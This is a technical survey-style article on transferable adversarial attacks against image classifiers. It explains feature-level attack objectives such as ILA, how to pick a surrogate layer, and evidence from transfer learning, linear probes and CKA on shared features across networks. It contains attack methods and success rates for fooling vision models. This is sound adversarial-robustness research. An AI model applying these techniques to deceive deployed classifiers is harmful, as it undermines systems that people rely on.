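# Shared features across image classifiers and the choice of layer in transfer attacks

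## Feature-level attacks and the choice of a layer

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier puts it in the wrong class. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Without the weights, they can still run the calculation on a network of their own, and the altered image often fools the original classifier too. Researchers call this transfer.

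Transfer attacks are much less reliable than direct attacks. One popular way to improve them is to disrupt one of the network's hidden layers instead of targeting its final output. The usual advice is to choose a layer near the middle, because different networks are thought to compute similar things there. This advice is imprecise, since a modern network can have over a hundred layers and different architectures arrange them quite differently.

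### The attacker, the surrogate and the target

Let x be the clean image, y its true class, f the classifier and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from y. The attacker looks for an image x′ that makes the loss large while staying close to x:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The norm in the constraint is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the perturbation budget ε limits how far each value can move. The usual budget for ordinary photographs is 16/255, which lets each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, go up or down by at most 16, about 6% of the range. The standard way to solve the problem is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every value a small fixed step in the direction of the gradient's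 sign, clips the result back into the budget, and repeats.

The network on which the attacker does this is the surrogate model, and the unseen network that the image is meant to fool is the target model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured how much less often an attack fools the target than the surrogate, using 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, Inception-v3 17.7%, and a vision transformer 7.5%. Averaging the gradient over successive steps (momentum) raised the figures for those three targets to 57.9%, 37.4% and 14.5%. Plain I-FGSM overfits to the surrogate by exploiting quirks that other networks lack.

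Those percentages are transfer success rates for an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counts. In a targeted attack, the target model has to output the specific wrong class the attacker chose, which is much harder. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, ran a standard momentum attack on the class scores, with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and a randomly chosen target class for each image. ResNet-50 misclassified 45.5% of the perturbed images but put only 2.2% in the chosen class. They counted only images that both networks had originally classified correctly, so ResNet-50's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes.

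### Layers, blocks and stages

A classifier is a sequence of layers, each of which computes numbers, called activations, from its input. F_l(x) denotes the activations at layer l when the input to the classifier is x. In a convolutional network, a layer slides small filters over its input and produces one map per filter, so F_l(x) is a stack of maps, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Early layers detect edges and colours, later layers detect textures and parts of objects, and the last layer outputs one score per class. The patterns that activations detect are called features.

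VGG has the simplest design. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) stacked layers of 3×3 filters in a single line, so each layer's only input is the output of the one before it. Five pooling steps each halve the resolution, and the layers widen from 64 feature maps to 512. Three fully connected layers then produce the class scores.

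*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) describes Inception-v3, which replaces single layers with modules. Each module runs several filters in parallel on the same input and joins their outputs into one stack.

In the residual networks of *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), each block computes y = F(x) + x, adding a correction to its input x. The activations after, say, the tenth block are a running sum that still contains what earlier blocks added, except where a change of resolution requires a re-projection. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) replaced the sum with concatenation in DenseNet. Each layer takes in all the earlier maps of its block and appends a few of its own (32 in the ImageNet versions), so an early feature can remain unchanged in the activations a dozen layers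 later.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, which replaces convolution with self-attention. The model cuts the image into patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each into a vector, called a token. It adds an extra token to the sequence and uses that token's final state for classification. Each block first lets all tokens exchange information through self-attention, then processes each token separately, and adds the result of each step to a running sum. Attention spans the whole image from the first block, whereas a convolutional network's field of view widens gradually. Resolution and width stay constant throughout.

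A stage is a run of blocks at one resolution. Relative depth gives a layer's position on a scale from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, which makes it easier to compare networks of different lengths. The table counts weighted layers for VGG-16, modules for Inception-v3, residual blocks for ResNet-50, dense layers for DenseNet-121 and transformer blocks for ViT-Base. Inputs are 224×224 pixels, except for Inception-v3, which takes larger images.

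| Network | Blocks in each stage | Resolution of each stage | Relative depth at which each stage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, then 3 fully connected | 224, 112, 56, 28, 14 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.44, 0.63, 0.81 |
| Inception-v3 | 3, 5, 2 | 35, 17, 8 | 0.30, 0.80, 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 56, 28, 14, 7 | 0.19, 0.44, 0.81, 1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6, 12, 24, 16 | 56, 28, 14, 7 | 0.10, 0.31, 0.72, 1 |
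| ViT-Base | 12 | 14 throughout | no boundary |

The term "middle layer" is ambiguous. The second of four stages ends at a relative depth of 0.44 in ResNet-50 and 0.31 in DenseNet-121, and in both networks the halfway point by block count falls inside the third stage. ViT-Base has twelve blocks, and its layout does not distinguish the sixth from the fifth or the seventh.

### Two objectives with a free layer

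A feature-level attack computes its objective on the activations of a hidden layer. The simplest version ignores the class scores altogether. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, pushed the activations at one layer as far as they could from where the clean image puts them:

$$\max_{x'} \; \lVert F_l(x') - F_l(x) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

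The attack first adds random noise to the image, because at x′ = x the distance is zero and there is nothing to enlarge. It then runs the image through the surrogate as far as layer l, takes the gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels, steps along its sign, clips and repeats. It needs no label and no layer beyond l. Naseer and colleagues had noticed that running I-FGSM for more steps reduces both the distortion it causes inside the network and its transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, so the obvious thing to try was enlarging the distortion directly. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports that larger disturbance in the middle layers generally goes with higher transfer.

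The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) is more selective about which disturbance it wants. It begins with an adversarial image x′ that some other attack has already made, for instance ten steps of I-FGSM, and records the change this image causes at layer l. It then looks for a second image x″, within the same budget, whose own change at layer l reaches as far as possible in that direction. In the form that Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) gave it in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, the objective is a dot product:

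$$\max_{x''} \; \Delta''_l \cdot \Delta'_l, \qquad \Delta'_l = F_l(x') - F_l(x), \quad \Delta''_l = F_l(x'') - F_l(x)$$

The dot product equals the length of Δ′ times the length of the projection of Δ″ onto it. Since x′ is fixed, the length of Δ′ is too, so the attack maximises the projection. A change at right angles to Δ′ adds nothing to the dot product, whereas the attack of Naseer and colleagues counts a change in any direction. It makes sense to prefer the known direction because x′ already transfers far better than random noise, so its direction must be useful even if it isn't the best one. Working in a hidden layer helps because the budget limits the size of the change in the pixels but leaves the size of the change at layer l much freer, since two images equally close to the original can change F_l by very different amounts.

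Both objectives contain l, but neither determines its value. Any layer gives a valid optimisation problem with a usable gradient. The attacker can't pick the layer with the largest score, because layers differ in size and scale, so distances at different layers aren't comparable. Targeted versions also require the attacker to fix l before optimisation starts. The Activation Attack, covered in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), moves the activations at layer l towards those of an image from the chosen class. Inkawhich and colleagues train small classifiers to recognise the chosen class from the activations at layer l.

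The layers chosen in practice vary. Naseer and colleagues used the third convolution of VGG-16's third stage, the seventh of its thirteen convolutions. Their stated reason was that images made on VGG networks transfer well, which explains the choice of network more than the choice of layer. They also reported that Inception and ResNet surrogates did not distort enough for the attack to work, an early hint that what works for one architecture may not work for another. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, Huang and colleagues (2019) attacked a plain convolution before the first Inception module, at relative depth 0 in the table. Vision transformers offer more choices because each block has several sets of activations. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) lists the query, key and value vectors inside the attention step as well as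 the output token, which makes 48 candidates for ViT-Base.

An attacker could avoid choosing a layer by disturbing all layers at once, as the earlier method Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP) does. In the 2019 comparison, which used the team's own re-implementation of TAP, Inception-v4 still classified 21.5% of the TAP images correctly. ILA started from those images, concentrated on one well-chosen layer, and reduced that figure to 16.3%. This modest gain suggests that choosing a layer is worthwhile.

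### The 2018 hypothesis

In *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, the first ILA paper, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) give a reason for choosing one layer over another. They view a network as a hierarchy, with primitive features at the bottom and the most abstract at the top, and conjecture that different networks have similar low-level features up to a particular layer, after which their features diverge. The attacker should then aim at the latest layer whose features are "still general enough to be found in other models", because disturbing those features should also disturb them in the target model.

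Huang and colleagues (2018) give a separate reason to choose the latest layer with shared features, since sharing alone would not favour it over an earlier one. They argue that the disturbance they add is close to unstructured noise and that each further layer dampens it, so adding it at a later layer preserves more of it.

Huang and colleagues experiment with four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, SENet-18, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet) trained on the 32×32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget equivalent to about 4/255. They find that attacks on some intermediate layers transfer much better than attacks on the output, but they do not compare the features of one network with those of another. In their closest test, they attack single channels of ResNet-18 and find that the channels whose activations vary most across the dataset give the best transfer to GoogLeNet. They take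 this as a sign that such channels carry information the networks share. That is plausible, but a channel that varies a lot may instead matter more to ResNet-18's prediction.

Inkawhich and colleagues later proposed that the layer with the highest targeted success marks the point where features change from general to model-specific. But if attack success is used to locate that point, the point can't also explain why attacks work best at that layer. Testing the explanation requires evidence about shared features that doesn't come from attacks. It also helps to split the hypothesis into claims that could be false independently of one another.

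- **Networks share features up to some depth.** This is a claim about networks and needs no attack to test. Features are general if they serve other tasks or turn up in other networks, and specific if they belong to one task or one network. Experimenters can reuse a network's layers for a new task, or show the same images to two independently trained networks and compare the activations. The claim would fail in its 2018 form if similarity faded gradually, with no layer at which networks part ways, or if the parting point depended on which two networks one compared.
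- **Attacking at that depth transfers best.** The test is a layer sweep, which repeats the same attack at each depth of the surrogate and measures transfer every time. A peak somewhere in the middle is not enough. It has to fall where sharing ends, since a peak could also arise from how far a given layer can be pushed, or from how much of the push survives the layers above it.
- **The attacker can find the depth in advance, for any architecture.** Someone who has to try images on the target to settle l has given up the premise of a transfer attack. Huang and colleagues proposed a rule that reads l off the surrogate alone, and checked it on their four convolutional networks. A rule of that kind could work even if the explanation in terms of shared features were wrong. Equally, the explanation could be right and still yield no usable rule for a vision transformer, which has no stage boundaries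 to steer by.

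## What transfer learning shows about general and specific layers

The idea that a network's features run from general to specific comes from work on the practical question of how much of a network trained for one task engineers can reuse for another. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured this layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, which is still the usual reference for the idea. They started from the common observation that the first layer of an image network nearly always learns the same filters, edge detectors at various angles and blobs of colour, whatever the dataset or training objective. The last layer is specific to its dataset, since each of its outputs stands for one class. The features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere in between, and Yosinski and colleagues wanted to know where, and whether the change happens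 at one layer or over several.

### Copying and freezing layers

"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" (Yosinski et al., 2014) defines the features a network learned on task A as general to the extent that a network for task B can use them. A layer is therefore general or specific only relative to some task B.

For the main experiment they divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained the same network on each set, an eight-layer design known as AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. This gave them two base networks, baseA and baseB. For every n from 1 to 7 they then built two kinds of hybrid:

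- **AnB, the transfer network.** Copy the first n layers of baseA and freeze them, so that further training can't change them. Give the layers above random weights and train those on B. If A3B classifies the images of B as well as baseB does, that is evidence that the third-layer features of baseA are general, at least as far as B is concerned.
- **BnB, the control.** Do the same with layers copied from baseB. The task never changes, so any loss must come from the cutting and retraining.

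They also trained versions of both in which the copied layers keep learning (AnB⁺ and BnB⁺). Each network took nine and a half days to train on one GPU, so there are only a few data points for each layer.

### Two reasons for the loss

BaseB classified 62.5% of its validation images correctly. The control matched it when n was 1 or 2, did worse from n = 3, was worst at 4 and 5, and nearly matched it again at 6 and 7. The retrained layers learn from the same data, on top of features that had already worked, yet they can't reach an equally good solution. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to fragile co-adaptation. When neighbouring layers train together, their neurons adjust to one another in ways that the upper layer can't relearn alone once the lower one is frozen. Near the output there is little left to relearn, so accuracy recovers.

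In the transfer networks, layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from A to B. Performance dropped slightly at layer 3 and more at layers 4 to 7. Comparison with the control shows that broken co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while features that suit A but not B caused most of it at layers 6 and 7.

The control matters a great deal to an attacker because it separates the loss caused by specificity from the loss caused by co-adaptation. A transfer attack leaves the target's layers joined as they were during training, so co-adaptation doesn't hinder it. With that loss set aside, specificity becomes the main problem only from layer 6, at a relative depth of 0.75. Without the control, the AnB curve seems to put the end of the general layers at a relative depth of about 0.4. Layers 6 and 7 of AlexNet are also fully connected layers of a kind that residual networks and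 vision transformers lack, since those networks go from the last block to the class scores in a single step. The clearest sign of specificity in the 2014 experiment is therefore in a part of the network that most current surrogates don't have. There was also no sharp boundary between general and specific layers, which makes it hard to apply a rule based on finding the last general layer.

### The distance between tasks

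A random split leaves similar classes on both sides. ImageNet has 13 members of the cat family, for instance, and A and B each get six or seven of them. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second split in which the two sets were as different as possible, with 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 natural classes in the other. By the last copied layer, performance had dropped 8% for transfer between the random halves and 25% for transfer between man-made and natural classes. How general or specific a layer looks therefore depends on how similar the two sets of classes are.

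Even so, features from the distant task beat untrained ones. With random weights in the frozen layers, accuracy fell quickly when one or two layers were frozen and was close to chance with three or more, although the paper notes that other training settings might have done better.

When the copied layers could keep learning, the loss disappeared, and the AnB⁺ networks beat baseB by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% when at least five layers were copied. Longer training doesn't explain the improvement, because BnB⁺ trained for just as long and showed no such gain. The benefit of training on A's images lasted through 450,000 further training steps on B. So a layer that does badly when frozen may still hold a lot that is useful for the new task, and its frozen results partly reflect the effects of freezing.

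### Linear probes and where the peak falls

Most researchers now use linear probes, which take less compute. They freeze the whole network and train a single linear classifier for the new task on the activations at one layer. This measures something slightly different from the 2014 experiment. In AnB, layer 1 gets a nearly perfect score because the retrained layers can build on its features. A linear classifier can't build a dog detector out of edges, so layer 1 scores badly under a probe, and the score rises as the network processes the image further. The score peaks where the network has processed the image enough but hasn't yet discarded what the new task needs. This peak can come well after the last fully general layer.

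In many networks the curve falls again after the peak. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) proposes that any sufficiently large network splits into an extractor, which makes the classes linearly separable, and a "tunnel" above it, which compresses the extractor's output and makes the features worse for unfamiliar data. If so, the top of the extractor would be a natural layer for an attacker to try.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, found that tunnels are common but not universal. They trained 64 VGG-style networks, ResNets and vision transformers, fitted 8,604 probes, and measured how much of the best accuracy on unfamiliar datasets remained at the last hidden layer. Less than 80% remained in 39 networks, which they count as a strong tunnel, and four networks had practically no tunnel. The tunnel's position depended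 on the training data. In one VGG-style network, the decline started at layer 9 of 17 after training on 32×32-pixel images and at layer 13 after training on 224×224-pixel images. Training on more classes did the most to raise the share that remained, and random cropping and flipping raised it from 64% to 78% on average. Whether the network was convolutional or a transformer mattered least of the variables they tested.

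The CIFAR-10 networks behind the 2018 hypothesis learned only ten classes from tiny images, and both conditions make the decline start at an earlier layer. A depth that suits those networks may be too shallow for the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Harun and colleagues also probed widely used ImageNet models and found a tunnel only in ResNet-50. That exception matters for transfer attacks because ResNet-50 is a common surrogate.

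*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) compared the best earlier layer with the last hidden layer on altered versions of the original task. For ResNets, the earlier layer did better by 16.8 percentage points on digits whose colours mislead the classifier, and by 1.6 to 6.3 points on three other datasets. For vision transformers, it ranged from 1.3 points better to 0.2 points worse. Architecture may explain this difference, but the paper used public weights, so the two families also differed in training recipe. Since the 2024 study controlled for the recipe and saw little effect of architecture, I would put more weight on the recipe.

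### Vision transformers, block by block

*Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, March 2026) probed a vision transformer, ViT-Base, at every depth. The network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet with 14 million images, and probed on eleven datasets ranging from flowers and pets to sketches and noisy photographs. The last blocks stayed strong on data close to the pretraining images. As the data moved further away (a distribution shift), they got worse and intermediate blocks overtook them. When the network was first fine-tuned on the dataset being tested, the last blocks again had the best features. Earlier work had found an advantage for intermediate layers only in vision models trained to predict an image piece by piece, and had attributed it to the training objective. But that work tested on ImageNet, which the models had already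 seen in pretraining.

In November, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 15 models, 18 datasets and nearly 90,000 probes. The study probed eight sets of activations from every block, or 96 in ViT-Base. After attention, a block widens each token, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the token again. The activations just after the nonlinear function gave the best features in 64.8% of the 270 pairings of model and dataset, while the block's final output, which people normally probe, did so in 5.9%.

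The best depth was less predictable. It was most often the last block, but it varied with the dataset and moved earlier as the team corrupted the test images more heavily. Always using the activations after the last block's nonlinear function beat using the last block's output in 63.7% of pairings. On ViT-Base, however, this rule lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%, while the best choice for each dataset would have reached 65.2%. Language models were much more consistent, with the best depth staying roughly between 50% and 70% in the nine that the team probed. A middle layer is therefore a decent choice for probing a language model, but the vision results don't support such a simple rule.

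The best layer also varies with the task. In *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026), probes that estimate the joint angles of a hand improve steadily up to the last layer of the vision models. In *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), middle layers are generally best for detecting synthetic images, but the best one differs between test sets. *IRIS* (2026) examines a related choice, the depth from which to start adapting a pretrained transformer to a new task. The best starting point was a relative depth of 0.25 for the DINOv3 models and about 0.1 for AIMv2-L.

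### Why a general layer can be a poor place to attack

These experiments change the task and usually keep the network. In a standard transfer attack, the surrogate and the target have typically learned the same 1,000 classes but differ in architecture and weights. Evidence that a feature is specific to a task therefore doesn't show that it is specific to one network. Features just below the output are the most task-specific, and both networks need them. The class scores would be a poor starting point for learning new classes, but they mean the same thing in both networks.

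Features that are general across tasks may also be shared across networks. First-layer filters, for example, are useful for many tasks and appear in nearly every network. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which labels the concepts that individual neurons respond to, reports that different vision transformers learn similar concepts in their early layers and that some diverge in later layers depending on their pretraining. This makes the link plausible for early layers, but testing it properly requires directly comparing separately trained networks.

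Transfer learning also differs from an attack because it involves retraining. A probe, or the upper part of AnB, is trained on the output of the frozen layers, while the target of an attack isn't trained on the attacker's image. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) shows that retraining can hide differences between networks. It compares a trained ResNet-164 with an untrained one and finds that freezing lower layers and retraining the rest can make the two look more alike than model stitching does. Stitching joins the bottom of one network to the top of another and trains only a small connection between them, which is closer to the attacker's situation.

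Even perfect sharing wouldn't be enough, and the pixels themselves show why. Every network takes the same pixels as input, so no layer is more general. Suppose the attacker applies the distance objective of Naseer and colleagues there, with F₀(x) = x. For an image with d pixel values, the largest possible distance is

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert x'-x\rVert_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

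if no value hits the limits of black or white. Any pattern that moves every value by the full ε reaches it, including random static, which transfers badly. ILA fares no better at this layer. Its dot product is largest at x″ = x + ε·sign(x′ − x), which just pushes the changes in the starting image out to the edge of the budget. In the first convolution the objective rewards patterns that excite edge and colour filters, whether or not those patterns matter for the class. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect something similar further up, where layers before the best one "may not have solidified the class concepts".

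Probing results are also a misleading guide to which layer to attack. Attack tests normally start from images similar to the surrogate's training images, and the last blocks probe well on such images. Yet in the first ILA experiments, targeting some intermediate layers worked better than targeting the output.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, provide something close to a controlled test. The attacker has a public ViT-Base, and the target is a copy fine-tuned on another dataset. The surrogates share an architecture but differ in pretraining. MAE learns to fill in hidden patches, DINO learns without labels to give matching outputs for different crops of an image, and AugReg trains on labels. Zheng and colleagues measured how far an attack at each block could turn the tokens away from their clean values. They also compared three attacks with a budget of 10/255.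 PAP, an earlier method, disturbs shallow layers, and the attack of Naseer and colleagues is applied here to block 8. Their own attack, DTA, tries the first block and, if the tokens don't move enough, switches to the four later blocks whose tokens move most. The last three columns give the share of images the target got wrong, averaged over ten datasets.

| Pretraining | Easiest blocks to disturb | PAP (shallow layers) | Naseer and colleagues (block 8) | DTA (adaptive) |
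|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1–3 | 94.7% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| DINO | 7–9 | 23.0% | 82.5% | 88.1% |
| AugReg | 11–12 | 34.4% | 93.6% | 96.4% |

PAP, the shallow attack, works very well on the MAE surrogate but fails on DINO and AugReg. It is at a disadvantage because it makes one perturbation for all images, while the other two attacks tailor theirs to each image, but this did not hurt it on MAE. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that MAE's reconstruction task makes its later layers depend heavily on shallow features. The percentages also include images that the target would have misclassified anyway, so the true effect of the shallow attack on DINO and AugReg is even smaller.

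This is a hard case for the sharing explanation because each target inherited its early layers from the surrogate. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by keeping the original weights fixed and learning only small corrections to them. PAP still reached only 48.7% on DINO and 45.6% on AugReg, against 94.3% and 95.8% for DTA. Attacking the early features was therefore still the wrong choice for two of the three models, even though those features were nearly identical in surrogate and target.

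## How similar the layers of independently trained networks are

Transfer learning does not establish whether two separately trained networks share features. Researchers test this by giving both networks the same images and comparing their activations layer by layer.

### Why neurons can't be compared one by one

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their weights to the next layer, doesn't change the function the network computes. Because training starts from random weights, two runs could learn identical detectors but place them in different positions, so comparing neurons by position is meaningless. Layers in different architectures can also differ in size. The last convolutional stage has 512 feature maps in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50.

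Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made a first attempt to get round this by looking for the best pairing. They trained four AlexNet-style networks on ImageNet from different random weights, and all four ended up between 58.6% and 58.9% accurate. For every pair of neurons in the same layer of two networks, they computed the correlation between the activations over the validation images, then matched each neuron with its best counterpart. Some pairs were nearly perfect. But many neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5:

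| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons without a match | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

By this measure, two networks have the least in common at the fourth of their eight layers, a relative depth of 0.5.

Single neurons are probably the wrong thing to compare, so that result is not strong evidence against the usual advice. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that represents faces with six filters and another that uses five. Both represent the same thing, but the sixth filter has no match in the other network. They therefore also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other network. This worked in the first two layers, where on average 4.7 and 2.5 neurons were enough, respectively. In layers 3 to 5 the predictions were poor even when they allowed any number of neurons, and they could not tell whether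 the features really differed or the fitting had failed. Settling this requires a score that doesn't depend on how a layer divides its features among its neurons.

### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compares layers by how they arrange a set of images. Each layer puts some images close together and others far apart, and two layers are similar if they arrange the same images in the same way. This comparison doesn't require pairing their neurons.

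Let X be a table with one row for each of n images and one column for each neuron in a layer. Y is the same kind of table for a layer of another network, with the same images in the same order but possibly a different number of columns. Subtract from each column its mean. The product XXᵀ is then an n×n table whose entry (i, j) is the dot product of the activations for images i and j. YYᵀ is also n×n, however many neurons the other layer has, so the two tables can be multiplied entry by entry and the results added up:

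$$\sum_{i,j} (XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij} = \lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2$$

The squared norm on the right is the sum of the squares of all entries of YᵀX, so the same number also measures how strongly each neuron of one layer varies with each neuron of the other. It grows with the size of the activations. Dividing by what each table gives when paired with itself removes that dependence, and the result is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

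$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two n×n tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. It can't exceed 1, and it can't be negative because the numerator is a sum of squares.

Rotating the activations replaces X with XU, where UUᵀ is the identity matrix. Then (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XXᵀ, so CKA doesn't change. Reordering the neurons is a special case of this, so CKA can compare networks whose neurons are in different orders. Multiplying all activations by the same constant doesn't change CKA either, because the constant cancels, but stretching some directions more than others does.

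Kornblith and colleagues wanted a similarity measure whose score changes when a layer's activations are stretched unevenly. Most earlier measures were based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums of neurons in the two layers that correlate as strongly as possible. Basic CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation, including uneven stretching. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are images, provided the activations are linearly independent. Convolutional layers often have that many neurons.

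### An example with three images

Suppose that a layer of network A has one neuron, with activations 1, 0 and −1 on three images. A layer of network B has two neurons, one with the same activations and one with 1, −2 and 1:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & -2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every column already has a mean of zero. YᵀX has the entries 2 and 0, so the numerator is 4. XᵀX is 2. YᵀY has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √40, or about 6.32. CKA is therefore 4 / (2 × 6.32), or about 0.32.

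Halving the activations of B's second neuron gives 0.5, −1 and 0.5. The numerator stays at 4, but YᵀY now has 2 and 1.5 on its diagonal and a norm of 2.5, so CKA rises to 4 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.80.

Nothing about what B knows of A has changed. In both cases X is simply the first column of Y, and the next layer can read it off exactly. If the second neuron's activations are c times their original size, then

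$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9c^4}}$$

so making that one neuron large enough pushes the score as close to zero as one likes.

CKA therefore gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. The general formula makes this explicit. Let uᵢ be the directions along which the images spread out in X, with λᵢ the amount of variance along each, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

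$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

CCA has no such weights and would give 1 in both versions of the example. That score is uninformative here because, with three images and the mean removed, two independent columns can reproduce any third column exactly. B would score 1 against any one-neuron layer, including one that outputs random numbers.

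The distance that Naseer and colleagues maximise also depends mostly on directions that can become large, so their attack and CKA emphasise roughly similar directions. However, the target's decision may depend on a direction with little variance, and two networks could differ in that direction despite having a high CKA.

### What Kornblith and colleagues found

The main test in "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" uses ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one network, the test finds the layer of another network that a similarity measure scores highest. The correct match is the layer at the same position. CKA picked it in 99.3% of cases and linear regression in 45.4%, while the variants of CCA picked it in 1.4% to 15.1%, which is about as good as guessing.

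*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) points out that Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of similarity measures was not quite fair, because they fitted and scored the more flexible measures on the same images. This may be why those measures failed in layers with many neurons. In language transformers, whose layers all have the same width, all the measures did better than guessing. So the experiment is good evidence that corresponding layers are similar, but weaker evidence that only CKA can detect the similarity.

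The 99.3% is also a result about ranking. It means that layer 5, for example, resembles the other network's layer 5 more than its layer 4 or 6, but the resemblance could be strong or weak. An attacker can infer that networks process images in a similar order. This held for networks of different depths, with and without residual connections. The additional layers in deeper networks seemed to fit between those of shallower networks, which is some justification for comparing architectures by relative depth.

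Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. Only the early layers were similar across the two datasets, which fits the transfer-learning results.

The second experiment compared the layers of a single ResNet with one another. The outputs of the residual blocks resembled each other, especially within the same stage, but the activations inside the blocks did not. This is roughly what one would expect, because the block outputs form a running sum and neighbouring outputs share most of their terms. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) notes that high similarity between transformer layers may also partly reflect the residual path. An attacker who tries each block output in turn is therefore testing nearly the same activations several times within a stage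 and should expect similar results from neighbouring blocks, but this does not apply to activations inside the blocks.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that the directions two networks shared were mainly the high-variance ones, and that there were far fewer of them than neurons. In the last hidden layer there were about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10, so what the networks have in common there seems to be little more than the separation of the classes.

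### Too few images

CKA computed in the standard way gives a positive score even to unrelated activations, and the fewer images there are for each neuron, the higher that score is. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared tables of random numbers and pushed the score towards 1 just by adding columns. They quote an approximation for this case. For two unrelated tables with P columns each and N images, it simplifies to

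$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}$$

The problem is serious for any plot of similarity against depth, because P changes from layer to layer. The table gives the formula's values for ResNet-50 with 10,000 images. An experimenter can use every activation in a layer, or first average each feature map to one number.

| | End of first stage | End of last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation | 0.99 (802,816 columns) | 0.91 (100,352 columns) |
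| One average per feature map | 0.02 (256 columns) | 0.17 (2,048 columns) |

These are scores for pure noise. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but which layers it affects most depends on how the activations are processed. Using every activation inflates the scores of early layers more, while averaging inflates those of late layers more.

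A debiased version of CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an update to their paper, corrects for this. It stayed at zero on random data in tests by Murphy and colleagues. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose a correction that works with any similarity measure. They repeatedly shuffle the images of one network so that the rows no longer correspond, recompute the score each time, and count only the part of the original score that exceeds the level shuffling produces.

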